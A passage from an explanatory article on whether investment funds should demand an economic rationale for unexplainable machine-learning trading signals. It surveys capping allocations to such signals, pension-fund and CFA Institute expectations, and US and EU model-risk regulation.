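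He told the Financial Times that the change had been easier because AQR was in a very good period after a very bad one, and that in a bad period the approach would probably be "a little harder to explain" to investors. At the time, AQR's clients had not yet sat through a long loss from signals that nobody could explain, so their patience was untested.

### Black boxes whose answers can be checked

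The colleague's question is hardest to answer when a black box measures something that people can observe. In an example from Asness that Hopkins reports, an older method for reading company statements might add a point whenever the word "increasing" appears, so it would score a sentence about increasing embezzlement as good news. A language model reads the whole sentence and does considerably better.

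Nobody can follow the language model's arithmetic, but a validator can ask analysts to label 500 statements and compare their labels with the model's. If the labels match 90% of the time, the standard error of that rate is about 1.3 percentage points. The validator can therefore find out in a few days whether the model labels statements well, whereas judging a return forecast can take decades. The investor can also still state the bet, for example that share prices react slowly to what companies say.

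Forecasts of risk and trading costs are a similar case. The researchers at AQR consider both fairly predictable, and investors' trading does not destroy the patterns in them as it does with returns. A fund learns the true cost of an order soon after forecasting it, and it may place thousands of orders a week. A sensible version of the condition would exempt models whose output the fund can quickly check against facts, and still require a hypothesis where only returns can show whether the model works.

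### False comfort and easy copying

A rule that every model needs an explanation gives staff a reason to produce one, and language models can now write several for the same signal. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) warns that users often trust AI output without evaluating it critically, which leads to confirmation bias. An investor who believes an invented rationale may bet several times as much on the signal as it justifies, which can lead to large losses.

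This objection applies more to how committees judge explanations than to the condition itself. A committee can choose to count a rationale only if someone has tested a prediction based on it, and Man Group's rule against changing the hypothesis has a similar purpose. The committee can also track how often its own judgements are right. Suppose it has approved 20 rationales, each with one prediction that had an even chance of coming true by luck. Twelve correct predictions would mean little, since at least that many would come true by luck about a quarter of the time. Fifteen would be good evidence of skill, because at least that many would come true by luck only about 2% of the time.

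Opponents also worry that rivals can copy a readable signal more easily. An employee who moves to a competitor can remember a one-line formula but not 3,713 weights. How much this matters depends on why the signal makes money. Asness told ISN that classic value strategies are very resilient even though everybody knows about them. Unusual data, such as records of credit card spending, tends to lose its usefulness quickly once too many investors have it. AQR has stopped trading on some sources after a few profitable years.

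Secrecy doesn't require an unreadable model, though. Under the condition, the fund's own validators must understand the signal, which they can do without publishing it. A manager can tell clients that a strategy profits from investors who are slow to notice unsold goods, and keep the formula private. Unreadable models can also be stolen, because a rival can run a copied file of weights without understanding it.

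### Capping the stake instead of refusing

A fund can use signals it can't explain but give them less risk than it gives other signals. Institutional Investor's summary of AQR's research includes a similar idea, that even a very strong signal may deserve only a small weight if its history is short, because a short history gives only an imprecise estimate of its performance.

Suppose a fund holds a readable strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and considers adding an unexplained signal whose returns are uncorrelated with it. The signal's true Sharpe ratio is either 0.5 or zero. The table shows the combined portfolio's Sharpe ratio at different allocations of volatility to the signal relative to the strategy.

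| Volatility of the unexplained signal, relative to the readable strategy | If the signal works | If it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.35 |

With the stake at a quarter, the fund gets about half of the possible gain and risks a tenth of the possible damage. The small stake improves the expected Sharpe ratio if the signal has more than about a 12% chance of working, while an equal stake needs about a 41% chance. This is a strong argument against outright refusal, because few people who have tested a signal carefully would put its chance of working below 12%.

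The calculation assumes that the signal is uncorrelated with everything else, which is hard to know when the signal is unexplained. Suppose a fund holds 20 unexplained signals, each with a volatility of 1%. Their combined volatility is about 4.5% if they are independent, but about 14.5% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Signals that look independent in calm years may turn out to be the same bet on, say, small and illiquid companies. The fund should therefore cap the whole group of unexplained signals, and set the limit as if they would lose money together.

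The table also leaves out trading costs, which a fund pays even when the signal is worthless. A fund can raise the cap as live results come in or when a rationale passes its tests, but both take time, so a sensible starting cap may stay in place for years. As an entry test, the fund could use Rudin's proposal to accept a black box only when no readable model is about as accurate, provided it compares the two models on the same inputs and after costs.

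### What pension funds and professional bodies ask for

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, considers an outside equity manager only if the firm is at least five years old, the proposed strategy has a five-year record, and the results comply with the industry's reporting standards, according to its *Public Investment Manager Opportunities*. These minimums do not include interpretability.

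Five years is a short record for judging skill, as CalPERS's results show. *Global Public Equity Active Management Process* (Nzima and Carden, 2026) reports that CalPERS's active equity strategies had an information ratio (the excess return over the index divided by the volatility of that excess return) of 0.98 over the five years to December 2025, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.2. Over the ten years to June 2025, the ratio was 0.54 and the t-statistic about 1.7. The strategies' performance may reflect real skill, but the returns alone can't establish it.

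CalPERS's investment philosophy says the fund expects returns to come from behavioural biases, problems in market structure, and market dislocations. These correspond closely to the mistakes and constraints that a rationale can appeal to. CalPERS describes every group of strategies in its $79.5 billion active equity book as quantitative, in one case combined with fundamental research. Expecting returns from these sources doesn't commit the fund to asking for a hypothesis behind each signal. The fund is clearly interested in the subject, however, as its *Board of Administration Offsite Agenda* (2026) lists an hour in July with Robyn Grew, the chief executive of Man Group, on how asset managers see AI.

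California's teachers' fund, CalSTRS, has drafted principles that go further. As presented in Singh (2026), *Development of AI Governance Principles*, they would make staff responsible for any decision that AI influences and require them to be ready to "explain and stand behind" it. Human judgement would stay primary in decisions with material investment implications. The board was still discussing the draft in July 2026.

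The wording leaves room for black boxes. A staff member could explain the decision to hire a manager by citing its controls, its record after costs and the small size of the allocation, without being able to explain any of its trades. If the principle covers the trades too, it amounts to Lueck's condition. The board would have to say whether it does before a manager could know if an unexplained signal was acceptable.

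The CFA Institute asks for explanations suited to the people who use them. Traders and portfolio managers need quick, visual accounts of what drove a position, risk teams need scenario analysis and stress tests, and regulators and compliance officers need documents they can trace. The institute lists both models that are interpretable by construction and post-hoc explanations, which it associates with algorithmic trading. It doesn't treat black-box models as something to refuse. *Ethical AI in Finance*, a brief for the institute by Martirosyan and Fortune (2025), similarly recommends tools that make AI decisions defensible to clients, boards and regulators.

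*AI Washing* (2025) may be CFA Institute's most practical contribution for allocators, as it offers questions for testing managers' claims about their use of AI. A client who can't inspect a model can still ask which signals have no rationale, how much of the fund's risk they account for, and what would make the manager stop using them. The answers would show whether the manager has a policy on unexplained signals.

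### What the rules require

Regulators have mostly chosen testing and accountability over interpretability. American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 2026, when three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but considers interpretability measures or comparisons with other models more practical for the rest. A bank can therefore satisfy the guidance without an economic rationale for every model.

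In most cases, the regulators expect banks to validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs to use it sooner, they suggest monitoring the model more closely or limiting its use, which resembles the cap on unexplained signals. They also want banks to consider models as a group, because several may depend on the same data, assumptions or methods and fail together.

The guidance covers less than this may suggest:

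- The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They did not write it for hedge funds or pension funds.
- It is not enforceable. A bank that ignores it will not face criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.
- It leaves out generative AI, such as language models that write text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. Conventional machine learning is included.
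- Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, and also rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

If the last exclusion is read literally, a rule that buys shares according to the letters in their ticker symbols might not count as a model, because it has no theory behind it, even though a validator should reject that kind of rule.

The new guidance is also looser. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a consultancy's summary, notes that the regulators no longer expect an annual review or set out explicit duties for boards. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

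The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including documentation and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, that class covers software that judges people's creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance, but not models that pick shares for a fund. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

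Older European rules matter more to an investment firm. Firms that trade by algorithm have to test their systems and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, issued a statement on AI in services for retail investors, reminding firms that the existing rules still apply and that senior management should understand how the firm uses AI. Understanding how a system operates is a weaker requirement than having a reason for each position it takes.

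In the United States, the SEC has no rule that requires investment advisers to use interpretable models. In 2023 it proposed a rule about conflicts of interest when firms use predictive analytics with investors, but withdrew it in June 2025. Advisers still have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest, and the Two Sigma settlement was based on that duty and on the firm's inadequate procedures and supervision.

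The SEC also punishes false descriptions of models. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over misleading claims about their use of AI. A manager could face a similar case for telling clients that an economic rationale supports every signal while trading on some that nobody can explain.
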